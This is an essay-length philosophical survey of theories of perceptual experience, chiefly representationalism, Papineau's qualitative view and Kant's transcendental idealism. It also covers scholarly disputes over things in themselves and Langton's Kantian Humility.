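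For Burge, the mark of perception is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same while sensory stimulation changes. As the woman walks towards the apple tree, her retinal image of it grows, but the tree does not seem to her to grow. The stable size she sees corresponds to the tree, not to the image. Critics reply that psychologists assume from the start, when they model vision, that it aims at accuracy, so the success of their models cannot show that it does. Vision may only have to guide action.

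### Two men on a pavement

Size constancy shows what the visual system has to work out. Suppose the woman's eyes are 1.6 metres above a level pavement, and she sees two men, both 1.8 metres tall, one 5 metres away and the other 10. The nearer man takes up an angle of about 20 degrees at her eye and the farther man about 10, so the farther man's image on her retina is about half as tall. That image alone does not reveal his height, because a 90-centimetre toddler at 5 metres or an 18-metre tree at 100 metres would take up about the same angle.

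The visual system needs the farther man's distance to recover his height, and it can use the ground to work out that distance. The woman looks down at about 9.1 degrees to see his feet. If *h* is her eye height and *A* is this angle, his distance *d* is *h* / tan *A*, or 1.6 / tan 9.1°, which is 10 metres. If *v* is the angle he takes up in her view, his height is 2*d* × tan(*v*/2), or 20 × tan 5.15°, which is 1.8 metres. (The formula treats his middle as level with her eyes, which makes little difference here.) The same steps give 1.8 metres for the nearer man, so a visual system that corrected perfectly for distance would represent the two men as equally tall.

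Hill argues that human vision only partly corrects for distance. If you hold one thumb twice as far from your eyes as the other, the farther thumb takes up half the visual angle and looks smaller, but not half the size. Carl Granrud asked children aged five to ten to pick which of nine nearby objects matched a distant one in real size. They underestimated its size by 10% at 6.1 metres and by 16% at 61 metres. Jack Loomis asked people to adjust a line running away from them until it matched a line running across their view, and they made it 50% to 90% too long.

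Hill concludes that experience represents something between an object's visual angle and its true height. He calls this a Thouless size, after the psychologist Robert Thouless, who in 1931 described apparent size as a compromise between the two. A man's Thouless size depends on where he is seen from but not on who is looking, and he would have it from that spot even if nobody stood there. On Hill's account, experience therefore gives people access to mind-independent objects but not to their real sizes and shapes, which people grasp by combining experience with memory, thought and the control of their own movements.

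Hill's main reason is that if experience represented true sizes, it would nearly always be wrong, often by a wide margin, and theories that tie content to what a state succeeds in tracking do not allow this. But a state can be wrong by 10% without failing completely, just as a kitchen scale that reads 10% light still measures weight. Green, in *Hill on perceptual relativity and perceptual error*, distinguishes Hill's claim that experience represents properties that depend on a viewpoint from the claim that it does not represent size itself. Someone could accept that the farther man's experienced size depends on the viewpoint and add that the woman also sees roughly how tall he is. Gary Hatfield, in *On Perceptual Constancy*, doubts that perception aims at full constancy. He thinks the aim is representations stable enough to guide action and let people recognise things again. By that standard,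 the shrinkage that remains as things get farther away need not be a mistake.

### Feel, blur and attention

A woman can believe there is a churchyard behind her without the belief feeling like anything, yet the belief represents a churchyard, just as seeing one does. Critics conclude that representation cannot explain what seeing is like. Some representationalists side with McDowell's critics and reply that an experience, unlike a belief, can represent things for which a person has no concepts. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why requiring fewer concepts would make a state feel like something.

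*Argument from Imagination* (2025) distinguishes sensory states from thought. Visualising a book on a table presents the book visually, as seeing it would, although the book does not seem to be there in front of the person. Thinking about the book presents nothing in this way. This identifies the feature that belief lacks but does not explain it. Other representationalists say it is a basic fact about perceptual representation that there is something it is like to have it. Believers in mental paint have a similar gap, because they have to accept that only some mental states contain it.

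Blur is a more specific problem. When a short-sighted man takes off his glasses, his experience of the gravestones changes, but they do not seem to him to have become fuzzy. The difference appears to lie in the experience and not in anything it represents. Tye answers that the blurred experience represents less. It leaves open exactly where the edges of the gravestones are, whereas a clear view of a cloud represents the cloud as having indefinite edges. This handles the example well, provided that the man's experience without his glasses is just less specific.

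Block's objection from attention starts from an experiment that Marisa Carrasco and colleagues published in 2004. People kept their eyes on a central point while attending to one of two striped patches off to the sides. A patch with 22% contrast looked equal to one with 28% when people attended to the 22% patch, so attention changed how the patches looked. Representationalists can call either the attended or the unattended look an illusion, but it is hard to say which. If neither is an illusion, phenomenal character seems to have changed without any change in content.

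Jung (2026), in *Beyond Veridicality*, tries to avoid the choice by loosening the tie between content and accuracy. Jung proposes that attention's role in selecting things to act on also shapes an experience's content, so the content can change although neither experience is illusory. This is a significant concession, because someone who judges the patches equal because they look equal is wrong, and it is natural to trace her mistake to her experience. A less drastic reply is that experience represents contrast only approximately, within a range that might include both 22% and 28%.

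### Representation without presence

Naive realists object that a representation of the gravestones is a poor substitute for the gravestones themselves, since it could exist even if they had never stood there. Representationalists can reply that when the woman sees the churchyard, her experience has additional content, about that particular churchyard, that a hallucination would lack.

This still isn't presence in the naive realist's sense. But a matching hallucination would also seem to present gravestones, so the naive realist cannot rely on how things seem to the woman and needs a further argument, such as Campbell's.

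### "It's all paint"

David Papineau rejects both naive realism and representationalism in *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021). Fulkerson's review (2024) describes the contest between the two as one of the central debates of recent decades. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2023), Papineau accepts that experiences represent things, because they vary systematically with conditions around us and guide what we do. But he thinks they represent in the way that the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris" does, whose marks could have meant something else or nothing. Similarly, he holds that what it is like to see a yellow ball is an intrinsic feature of a person, and that the same feature could have represented something else. Block thinks that experience contains some mental paint, while Papineau says that "it's all paint". This would also explain transparency, because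 if experience is only paint, people who look for paint behind the scene will find nothing new.

His argument against representationalism has three steps:

1. Having a certain conscious experience is a concrete fact, with causes and effects.
2. Representing something is an abstract fact, which cannot cause anything or be caused.
3. So having a conscious experience is not the same as representing something.

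Step 2 relies on what happens in hallucination. If the woman's experience represents something yellow when nothing yellow is there, it seems to relate her to yellowness in general, and Papineau thinks a relation to something so abstract cannot make her kick a ball.

Byrne objects that numbers are abstract too, yet we may hear three bangs because there were three explosions. Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, replies that the number is not part of the cause. The cause is that there was an explosion, then a different one, then another, and no more, which we can state without mentioning the number three. Perhaps his opponents can likewise restate "her experience represents something yellow" without mentioning yellowness as an abstract thing. Adam Pautz recommends this, and adds that even a relation to an abstract property could count as a cause if a brain state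 underlies it, as many philosophers hold about mental properties in general. Papineau doubts both moves, but the disagreement is by then about causation, which philosophers dispute at least as much as perception.

Pautz gives a more direct argument in *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience* (2023). Suppose you see an orange move slowly to the right. Pautz claims that any correct account of what it is to have this experience must use the words "round" and "moving to the right", just as an account of what the Japanese flag is must mention a round patch. Representationalists can use these words because they say the experience represents something round. On the version of Papineau's view that Pautz discusses, the experience is a pattern of firing in the brain, and we could describe that pattern completely without mentioning anything round.

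Papineau accepts that this conflicts with common sense, but replies that common sense is unreliable here. If someone sees a box beyond an orange, it is not obvious that the part of her experience corresponding to the box is itself farther away. This reply counts against the view that experiences have spatial properties, but Pautz claims only that they represent them. Papineau also has to explain why experiences seem to be about shapes if, in themselves, they are not. Pautz observes that if objects of different shapes regularly caused different headaches, nobody would think the shapes were part of the nature of the headaches. Papineau can point to the orderliness of vision, in which some elements move when we move and others do not. That would explain why we take what we see to be independent of us, but it is less clear that it would explain why the orange looks round.

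### A brain with no surroundings

Both sides have to decide what to say about a brain exactly like the woman's that forms by chance in empty space and works normally for a few minutes. Papineau thinks it would have all her experiences, but that they would represent nothing, since the brain has no regular connections with anything outside it. Some representationalists, whom Pautz calls externalists, hold that what an experience is like depends on which features of the environment the brain's states track. They must deny that the lone brain shares her experiences, which is hard to accept, since the two brains are the same inside.

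Pautz is an internalist, who holds that the brain's own activity is enough for it to represent something round. But the lone brain has never interacted with round things, so he concludes that representing something in experience is not a physical relation, though it depends on the brain. Papineau calls this "a kind of magic". Pautz would rather accept an unexplained relation than deny that the experience of an orange involves roundness.

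These choices affect how much it matters that an experience is accurate. Suppose a brain in a vat has always been connected to a computer and has an experience of a yellow ball whenever the computer is in a certain state. If an experience represents whatever it regularly occurs with, the brain's experience represents that state of the computer and is usually accurate. Angela Mendelovici objects that such a brain is surely mistaken about something. Papineau shares the intuition but doubts that she has explained it. Hill's proposal has a milder form of the same problem. To avoid concluding that people constantly misperceive sizes, he holds that they perceive Thouless sizes, so their experience is right about less than they suppose.

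On internalist views, by contrast, error can be widespread. Pautz mentions a version on which the colours and shapes that experience represents belong to nothing in the world. In *Attenuated Representationalism*, Mendelovici uses perspectival contents to argue that perceptual experience does not present the world as we take it to be. A representationalist can therefore agree with the naive realist that the woman sees the churchyard itself, but representationalism alone does not establish whether its gravestones are grey.

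## Kant: knowledge of appearances, not of things in themselves

A representationalist may doubt that the gravestones in a churchyard are really grey, but will rarely doubt that they stand a few metres apart and have stood there for years. Immanuel Kant denied that space and time belong to things as they are in themselves. He argued mainly from the fact that people seem to know a good deal about space without having to look, rather than from illusions or hallucinations.

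### How geometry is possible

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Kant uses the example that two straight lines cannot enclose a space. He calls a proposition analytic if its truth follows from the concepts in it, as with "All bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic if it does not. The proposition about straight lines is synthetic, because the concepts of a straight line and of the number two contain nothing about enclosing. Observation cannot establish it either. Someone who had learned geometry by measuring could say only that nobody has yet found two straight lines that enclose a space, whereas geometers say that there can't be any. Their knowledge is a priori, meaning that it does not rest on experience. In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), Kant asks how such knowledge is possible.

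Kant answered that objects, so far as we can know them, must conform to our way of knowing. In an analogy that the astronomer Arthur Eddington used in 1939, a man who always fishes with a net of two-inch mesh can know before he casts it that everything he catches will be at least two inches long. He can know this without studying fish, but it gives him no information about the fish that slip through. Kant thought that human sensibility, our capacity to be affected by objects, has two forms, space and time, and that whatever we perceive must appear in them, which is why geometers can say in advance how every object of perception will be arranged.

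Kant held that thought has forms too. These are twelve basic concepts, the categories, which he derived from the kinds of judgement that people can make. The concept of cause, for example, comes from judgements of the form "if this, then that". Kant agreed with Hume that we never observe that one event must follow another, but he argued that we could not experience events at all without the concept of cause. Someone who looks over a house may see the roof first and then the ground floor, but she could have looked in the opposite order. If she watches a ship drift downstream, she has to see it upstream first. Her perceptions follow one another in both cases, yet she takes only the ship to have changed. Kant argued that she can do this because she supposes that a rule fixes the order of the ship's positions. P. F. Strawson objected in 1966 that this confuses two necessities. If the ship moved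 downstream, she had to see it upstream first, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream.

### Five arguments about space

Kant argues that space is a form of sensibility in a few dense pages of the *Critique* called the Transcendental Aesthetic. His first argument is that nobody could get the idea of space from experience, because to see a cup as beside a tomato, I must already represent them as being in different places. An empiricist can reply that I might acquire the idea of space by seeing things beside one another. I also could not see the tomato as red without being able to represent red, and nobody concludes that red is a form of sensibility. To distinguish space from colour, Kant's first argument already relies on geometry. He thought that geometers can construct shapes without relying on any sensation, whereas nobody can represent a colour before sensing one.

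Kant next claims that we can think of a space with nothing in it but can never represent the absence of space. This may be only a limit on human imagination, which would be poor evidence about what could exist. Kant can partly accept this objection, because he is describing human sensibility.

Kant gives two further arguments that space is an intuition, his word for a representation that relates immediately to an individual thing, and not a general concept. The first is that particular spaces, such as a kitchen and a churchyard, are parts of a single space, and we can think of them only as regions within it. Tomatoes, by contrast, are instances of the concept "tomato", not parts of one larger tomato. The second is that we represent space as infinite. Space contains all its parts, whereas the concept "tomato" applies to any number of possible tomatoes without containing them. Kim (2024), in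 *The Meaning of 'Refutation' in Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, takes Kant to be analysing a capacity that we already use successfully. To represent several spaces, we must be able to place them within a larger one, which must itself lie within a larger one, and so on.

The fifth argument returns to geometry. If space is an intuition we have before we perceive any object, geometers can consult that intuition as well as concepts and measurements. When they construct a triangle in it, they find that any two sides together are longer than the third. The result holds for every triangular object we can see, because all these objects must appear in the same space. Kant believed no other theory could explain geometry.

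Kant concluded that space is neither a property of things in themselves nor a relation between them. He reasoned that nobody can intuit a thing's properties before the thing exists. But we intuit space before we meet any objects, so space cannot belong to them independently of us.

### Could space be both?

The fisherman's catch shows why many philosophers have rejected this last step. He knows from the net alone that whatever he catches will be at least two inches long, yet the fish were that long before he caught them. In the same way, space might be both a form of our sensibility and a feature of things in themselves. Adolf Trendelenburg, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, accused Kant of overlooking this possibility, and his long quarrel with Kuno Fischer made the "neglected alternative" famous. Kant's reasoning shows at most that our representation of space does not come from things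 in themselves, so they could still be in space.

Kant replies by asking why the conditions under which we can construct a triangle in our minds should necessarily hold of a triangle that exists in itself. If things in themselves were spatial, their agreement with our geometry would be an accident, and geometry would not be necessarily true of them. Paul Guyer objected in 1987 that this argument relies on a stronger necessity than Kant is entitled to. Any fish caught in a net with a two-inch mesh must be at least two inches long, but no particular fish had to grow to that length. Similarly, it may be necessary that whatever we perceive is spatial, even if the things we perceive are spatial in themselves. Their agreement with our geometry would not be an accident either, because we would never perceive anything that was not in space.

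Bertrand Russell thought that Kant had not explained the necessity. He argued in 1912 that our nature is a fact about the world like any other and might change, so if arithmetic holds only because of how our minds work, two and two might make five tomorrow. Without a further argument, the Aesthetic supports only the conclusion that we have no right to say that things in themselves are in space, whereas Kant claims that they are not.

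### Maps in the brains of young rats

Neuroscientists have found something like the fisherman's net in the brains of rats. Some cells in and around the hippocampus respond to the animal's position or heading. A place cell fires when the rat is in one particular spot. A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor, and a head-direction cell fires when the rat faces a certain way, wherever it is. In 2010, groups in Trondheim and London reported recordings from pups about 16 days old, when they first leave the nest to explore. The pups' head-direction cells already worked much like those of adults, but their place cells were less reliable, and regular grid patterns took several more days to develop. Both groups later found head-direction cells in pups that had not yet opened their eyes.

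Linda Palmer and Gary Lynch titled their commentary on the 2010 results "A Kantian View of Space". The results count against the idea that a rat builds its whole sense of space from what it learns by exploring. They don't show that this sense develops without any experience, because the pups had already crawled about and touched and smelled things in the nest.

Kant's claim was also mainly about where our representation of space comes from, not when it develops. Kim points out that he called this representation "originally acquired", meaning that we get it from our own faculties and not from objects. More importantly, the recordings leave the neglected alternative as open as it was before, because both sides of the dispute about space can accept them. A realist will say that rats develop these cells because their ancestors had to find their way around a world that really was spatial. A Kantian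 will say that rats, brains and electrodes are themselves objects that appear to us in space, so studying them cannot tell us whether space exists apart from the way we perceive.

### Curved space

Kant took space to be Euclidean. In the 1820s and 1830s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published geometries that reject Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, and mathematicians later proved that these are consistent if Euclid's is. Bernhard Riemann described others. A triangle on a globe gives an idea of how such a geometry works. Its sides run from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole. All three angles are right angles, so they add up to 270 degrees instead of the 180 that Euclid's geometry requires.

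According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, massive bodies curve space as well as time. Starlight passing the edge of the sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, and half of that is due to the curvature of space. Eddington's 1919 eclipse expedition supported this prediction, and later measurements have confirmed it very precisely. Physicists therefore have good evidence that the space around the sun is not exactly Euclidean.

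Non-Euclidean geometry does not by itself refute Kant, and it supports his claim that Euclid's postulate is synthetic, since the postulate can be denied without contradiction. Its use in physics is more damaging, because physics concerns the objects we perceive, and Kant thought Euclidean geometry was certain for them. Strawson suggested that Kant was right about the geometry of how things look to us and can be imagined. But geometry would then no longer tell us in advance about the objects of physics, which is what Kant wanted to explain. In 1920 Hans Reichenbach distinguished two meanings of "a priori" in Kant, "certain for all time" and "a condition for having objects of knowledge at all". He kept only the second, because physicists need some principles about measurement before they can test a theory. On his account, however, these conditions change as science does, so they cannot be permanent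 forms of human sensibility.

Kant's argument from geometry was his best evidence that space is a form of sensibility, but it relied on a certainty that geometers turned out not to have. Einstein still did not show that space belongs to things in themselves, since Kant would count everything astronomers measure as appearance.

### Contradictions about the world as a whole

Kant had another argument, which he presented as an indirect proof. He claimed that if we take the world in space and time to exist in itself, we can prove contradictory things about it. He called these conflicts the antinomies. The first begins with two proofs about time:

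- The world had a beginning. Otherwise an infinite series of events would already have run its course, and an infinite series is one that can never be completed step by step.
- The world had no beginning. Otherwise there would have been empty time before it, and no moment of empty time differs from any other in a way that could explain why the world began just then.

One argument appears to prove that the world is finite in space, and a parallel argument appears to prove that it is infinite. Kant reasoned that if the world is a whole that exists in itself, it must be either finite or infinite. Since he took the proofs to rule out both, he concluded that it is not such a whole. For Kant, the world of appearances reaches only as far as we can extend our experience. We can always look for an earlier event, but no completed series of earlier events exists.

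The second antinomy is a dispute about whether things are ultimately made of parts that have no parts of their own, or whether every part has further parts. Kreines, in *Things in Themselves and Metaphysical Grounding*, compares the two sides to rival accounts of a stack of turtles on which the earth rests. In one there is a last turtle, and in the other every turtle rests on another. Kant thought that people are drawn into such disputes because human reason looks for a complete explanation of everything that depends on something else. This is a good habit in scientists, but it tempts us to assume that a complete series of conditions must exist.

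The antinomies can close the gap that Trendelenburg found only if their proofs are sound, and most philosophers have found mistakes in them. Russell objected in 1914 that a series can have an end without having a beginning. The negative whole numbers, for instance, end at minus one but have no beginning. The proof that the world is infinite in space assumes that a finite world would need empty space around it. But in Riemann's geometry, space itself can be finite and have no edge, like the surface of a globe. A realist who rejects even one proof on each topic can say that the world in itself is either finite or infinite, and that nobody yet knows which.

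### The rain and the rainbow

Kant held that space and time are empirically real, meaning that everything we can experience through the outer senses really is in space, and all our experiences really are in time. Tables and tomatoes are therefore not illusions. But space and time are also transcendentally ideal, meaning that they are nothing at all if we consider things apart from the conditions of human sensibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* distinguishes two corresponding senses of "outside me." A tomato is outside me in the ordinary sense, because it is somewhere in space other than where my body is. It is not outside me in the second sense, because, as the thing it appears to be, it does not exist independently of how human beings represent things.

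Kant uses the example of a rainbow in a sunny shower. In physics, we can correctly call the rainbow a mere appearance and the rain the thing in itself, because the raindrops are there for everyone, whereas the coloured band depends on where the viewer is standing. But in Kant's deeper sense, the drops, their round shape and the space through which they fall are also only appearances. A physicist who moves from the rainbow to raindrops, and then to molecules, learns more about appearances without coming any closer to things in themselves. Kant also counted things that nobody can see as appearances. For example, we infer a magnetic matter from the way iron filings move near a magnet, and we might perceive it directly if our senses were finer.

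Kant placed Locke's distinction between shape and colour within the world of appearances. Colours and tastes vary from one person to another and depend on the sense organs, while space is the same for every human being. He warned against using colour to illustrate the ideality of space, because someone who says that a rose only looks red still treats the rose as a thing in itself.

Kant's view of time met more resistance. Several critics told him that even if outer things are only appearances, our own thoughts and feelings certainly change, and change is possible only in time. Kant accepted the whole argument but replied that time is real as the form in which I am aware of my own states, and that a being who knew me without this form might not find any change in me. This is hard to accept. The tomato can appear round without my mind being round, but it is less clear that my experiences could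 appear to follow one another unless something really did.

### A proof that there are things outside us

Critics accused Kant of making the existence of bodies as doubtful as Descartes had. In the "Refutation of Idealism", a short passage he added to the second edition of the *Critique*, Kant addressed the person who is sure of her own mind but doubts everything else, and tried to use her certainty against her doubt.

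1. I am aware of my experiences as having a definite order in time.
2. To determine an order in time, I must perceive something that persists.
3. This cannot be something in me, because all I find in myself is a succession of representations, which I can order only in relation to something that persists.
4. So I must perceive persisting things outside me, and not merely have representations of them.
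5. So my awareness of my own existence in time proves that there are objects in space outside me.

Suppose a woman now remembers both smelling coffee and hearing a door slam. Neither memory has to include when the event happened. To work out which came first, she may recall that the kitchen clock showed eight when she smelled the coffee and half past when she heard the door. Kant's own example is the sun, whose movement we judge in relation to objects on the earth. He claimed that we could not have inner experience in general unless we had outer experience in general. He accepted that some experiences of outer objects are not genuine, since people dream and have delusions.

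Step 4 is the weak point. Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that arguments of this kind usually show only that we must believe something, or that things must seem a certain way to us. A brain in a vat could order its experiences by a clock that it only seemed to see. Kant argues that we must have an outer sense even to imagine outer things, but the sceptic can ask how Kant knows that we do not merely seem to have one.

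Kim suggests that critics have misunderstood what Kant meant by a refutation. In an essay on book piracy, Kant "refuted" the claim that someone who buys a book may reprint and sell it. He removed the reason for the claim by finding the mistake hidden in it, which was to assume that owning the paper and ink includes the author's right to address the public. On Kim's reading, he does the same to the sceptic, who assumes that we know our own minds immediately and have to infer everything else. This makes the passage more convincing and its conclusion more modest, because it would lead a sceptic to suspend judgement without proving that there are bodies.

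Readers also disagree about how much a successful proof would establish. Step 5 places objects outside us in the ordinary, spatial sense, so someone who thinks those objects depend on minds could accept it. In *Kant and Mendelssohn about Idealism*, Horácio de Sá Pereira (2025) argues that the proof succeeds only if it can show that we need a persisting thing in itself. That would be awkward for Kant, who denied that we can know things in themselves.

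### One world or two?

The first published review of the *Critique*, which Christian Garve wrote and J. G. H. Feder shortened and rewrote in 1782, treated Kant as a follower of Berkeley. Kant was furious, but the reviewers had some evidence. He had written that bodies are "nothing other than a species of my representations", and that the whole world of bodies would disappear if we took away the thinking subject. He replied that he was an idealist only about the form of experience, and that its matter, or sensory content, arises because something independent of us affects our senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not separate him from Berkeley as clearly as he thought, because Berkeley also believed that something outside us, God, causes our sensations.

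Phenomenalist readings of Kant still have defenders, in stronger and weaker versions. Guyer is one of the few recent scholars who take Kant to identify bodies with representations. But Kant also calls bodies the objects of our representations, often in the same sentences, and my perception of a table is not the table I perceive. A milder version holds that bodies owe their shapes and sizes to the content of our experience, and their existence partly to that content and partly to things in themselves. "Experience" here means something like the most unified and lawful account of the world that everyone's perceptions together support, not what any one person perceives, so it can include magnetic matter and bodies nobody has seen. Quentin Meillassoux has questioned whether such an account can make sense of events that happened before there were any minds.

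James Van Cleve and Anja Jauernig read Kant as holding that appearances and things in themselves are two different kinds of object. A simple argument for this reading is that appearances would not exist without minds to experience them, while things in themselves would, so no appearance can be a thing in itself. A defender of the one-world view can reply that the objects would still exist without minds but would not appear to anyone.

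That reply has support in the second edition, where Kant writes that "the same objects can be considered from two different sides". Henry Allison built the most influential methodological reading on passages like this one. On his reading, if we consider a tomato as something that human beings know, we must think of it as in space. We can also consider it simply as an object for some mind, leaving out the special conditions of human perception. Both standpoints concern the same tomato, and neither reveals what it is "really" like.

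Van Cleve objected that he does not become barefoot when we consider him apart from his shoes. Leaving space out of our description of the tomato gives us no reason to say that the tomato is not in space. On the most charitable version of Allison's view, Kant means only that objects considered in this general way cannot truly be called spatial. This would be true even if every possible object were in space, so it seems too weak to be Kant's claim. Allison can answer that the objection assumes objects are some way apart from every standpoint, but he would then have to show that Kant rejected that assumption.

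Recent work on Kant's German has also weakened the methodological reading. In 1974 Gerold Prauss argued that "thing in itself" is short for "thing considered in itself", so the phrase describes how philosophers consider things, not a kind of thing. Rosefeldt (2024), in *'In Itself'*, notes that Prauss supported this with a footnote listing 13 passages. Rosefeldt collected the verbs that "in itself" modifies in Kant's main critical works, such as verbs of being, knowing, existing and considering. Almost all of the uses concern what things are in themselves, not how anyone considers them. This favours readings on which the distinction between appearances and things in themselves concerns reality, though it does not settle whether there are one or two kinds of object.

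In a 2015 book, Lucy Allais defends a metaphysical two-aspect reading. On her reading, there is one tomato, and we perceive it directly, much as naive realists say. We know only its "essentially manifest" properties, which it has only in relation to how things can appear to beings like us. It also has a nature apart from these relations, about which we know nothing. Kant's remarks in the *Critique of Pure Reason* support such a reading. He writes that we learn only about relations through the outer senses, such as the places things occupy, their changes of place and the forces that move them, and that nobody can know a thing in itself through mere relations. Rae Langton takes a similar view, identifying things in themselves with substances that have intrinsic properties.

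Kreines admires Allais's account of appearances but objects to her account of what grounds them. On Allais's reading, Kant holds that relations must ultimately be grounded in something that is not relational. This is the same kind of reasoning as in the antinomies, which infer from something dependent that there must be something on which the whole series finally depends. Kant warns against relying on such reasoning, so it would be odd if his own belief in things in themselves rested on it.

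Marshall, in *Kant's One Self and the Appearance/Thing-in-itself Distinction*, defends the one-world reading by looking at what Kant says about people. Kant nearly always writes of a single self that appears in one way and is some other way in itself, and his ethics requires this. Moral duty binds a being who has animal desires and can also act on reason. If these belonged to two beings, Marshall says, it would be like an angel pushing around an animal. Marshall infers that if the distinction works the same way everywhere, a tomato is also the same thing as the thing in itself that appears as a tomato. Defenders of the two-world reading can reply that Kant has moral reasons for identifying the two in persons, and that these reasons don't apply to tomatoes.

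In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 45% of the 722 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards a one-world reading of Kant, and 35% favoured a two-worlds reading. Another 21% gave another answer or more than one, and 415 people skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it. The survey did not distinguish Allison's one-world reading from Allais's. Oberst (2015), in *Two Worlds and Two Aspects*, calls the dispute a textual stalemate and tries to combine the two views. Miles (2025), in *Much Ado about 'Something (Etwas)'*, argues that Kant was drawing four different contrasts. If they are right, no single reading will fit every passage.

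### Jacobi's objection

Kant's contemporary F. H. Jacobi said he could not enter Kant's system without presupposing things in themselves, but "with that presupposition I cannot remain in it". Kant says that we have sensations because objects affect us. If these objects are things in themselves, Kant is applying the category of cause to them, although he holds that we can use the categories to gain knowledge only of appearances. If they are appearances, they exist partly because of our experiences, and so cannot also produce those experiences.

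Kant's defenders usually begin with his distinction between thinking and knowing. We can use the categories to think of anything, including things we could never perceive, but we can know something only if we can also encounter it in space or time. So we can coherently think that things in themselves affect us. This answers the charge that Kant contradicts himself, but it does not explain what entitles him to assert that things in themselves exist and affect us when he says we can know nothing about them.

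Kant seems to have thought that the existence of things in themselves follows from the idea of appearance, since it would be absurd for there to be an appearance without anything that appears. The inference is fair once we agree to call tomatoes appearances, but it will not persuade a critic who thinks Kant has not shown that they are only appearances.

It is harder to explain how appearances can cause our experiences. Kant clearly believed that tomatoes cause our experiences of tomatoes, by way of light and eyes. Some scholars attribute to him a theory of "double affection", on which both things in themselves and bodies in space affect us, but this leaves two separate causal stories about a single sensation. Onof, in *Reality In-Itself and the Ground of Causality*, tries to combine them. On this account, the tomato causes my sensation in the ordinary way, while something in itself grounds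 the causal power of the tomato and every other body, and affects me only through that grounding. The two causes then no longer compete, but we cannot say how the grounding works. The problem is easier for readers who think that the tomato and the thing in itself are one thing, because on their view the tomato's existence does not depend on my experience of it.

### Are things in themselves idle?

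Kant's successors, beginning with J. G. Fichte, thought it better to drop things in themselves. Things in themselves explain nothing in particular, since we can't say which feature of one makes a tomato round and not square. Kant remarked that nobody ever asks about them in experience. A critic can add that if physics would be exactly the same without them, we have no reason to believe in them.

Kant replied that things in themselves matter for ethics. He believed that everything people do in space and time follows from earlier causes according to laws of nature, and that people are morally responsible only if they are free from such causes. If the world in space and time were all there is, nobody could be responsible for anything. But if that world is only appearance, an action may be caused as it appears and yet free as it is in itself. The *Critique of Pure Reason* leaves this as a possibility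 that no one can prove or refute by studying the world. In his later *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argued that our awareness of moral duty entitles us to believe that we are free, but not to use freedom to explain any event.

Beizaei (2024), in *Transcendental idealism and Kant's reconciliation of determinism and libertarianism*, argues that none of the main readings, in its standard form, makes sense of this solution. If appearances and things in themselves are different objects, for example, then the free being is not the person we see keeping or breaking a promise, and it is unclear why we should praise or blame the one we see. Beizaei proposes that one human being has two sets of properties, those it has as an object of perception like ours and those it would have for a mind that grasped things without needing the senses. The free being and the person we see are then the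 same, but by Kant's own account we cannot know that such a mind is possible. Things in themselves therefore have a role in Kant's philosophy as a whole, but his main use for them disappears for anyone who thinks that people can be responsible even though their actions have ordinary causes.

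## Knowing the structure of the world but not its intrinsic nature

Someone can accept Kant's remark that we learn only about relations through the outer senses without agreeing that space depends on us. She can then say that we know mind-independent things, but only how they are related and what they do, not what they are intrinsically. A tomato's weight depends on how strongly it and the earth pull on each other. According to Locke, its redness is a power to affect perceivers. Physicists describe the mass of the tomato's electrons by how hard they are to accelerate, and their charge by what they attract and repel. Many philosophers have thought that there must be more to an electron than this, and some think that nobody will ever know what that is.

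### Langton's Kantian Humility

Rae Langton argued in *Kantian Humility* (1998) that this was Kant's own position. In her lecture notes *Three Kantian Theses*, she defines an intrinsic property, roughly, as one a thing could have even if nothing else existed. On her reading, things in themselves are substances with intrinsic properties, and appearances are the relational properties of those substances. Even shape counts as relational, because a tomato's roundness depends on how its parts are arranged.

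Jacobi complained that Kant says both that things in themselves affect us and that we know nothing about them. Langton's reading of Kant offers an answer, which she explains in notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare: if causal powers are not intrinsic properties, we can know that a thing has certain powers without knowing its intrinsic nature.

P. F. Strawson had objected that Kant never explained why knowing things only as they affect us prevents us from knowing them as they are in themselves. Langton found the missing premise in an essay of 1755, in which Kant argued against Leibniz. *The Path to Kantian Humility*, another of her lectures, sets out the contrast. Leibniz thought that substances never act on one another, but that God has arranged for each to reflect all the others, like clocks that tell the same time. He also thought that relations are nothing over and above intrinsic properties,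 so we can learn about the intrinsic properties from the relations. Kant replied that God could have created all the substances, with all their intrinsic properties, without thereby creating any relations among them. This gives Langton the following argument:

1. We can know a thing only in so far as it affects us.
2. A thing affects us through its causal powers, which are relational properties.
3. Relational properties do not reduce to intrinsic properties.
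4. So we cannot know the thing's intrinsic properties.

The conclusion does not follow without a further assumption. The height of a thermometer's column does not reduce to the temperature of the air, but a law connects the two, so people can read the temperature from the height. Perhaps laws connect intrinsic properties with causal powers in the same way. Langton could reply that people can check a thermometer against other signs of temperature, whereas they could detect an intrinsic property only through the powers that go with it. We might infer that some intrinsic property lies behind an electron's power to repel other electrons, but we would not know which one.

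Step 2 is also open to dispute. A lone electron could presumably still repel another if there were one, so its charge seems to pass Langton's test for being intrinsic. Langton answers that a thing has its powers only because of the laws of nature, and that the same thing could exist under other laws. Lucy Allais, who reads Kant similarly, argues in *Intrinsic natures* that Langton's division between causally inert intrinsic properties and causal powers is a problem both as a reading of Kant and in its own right.

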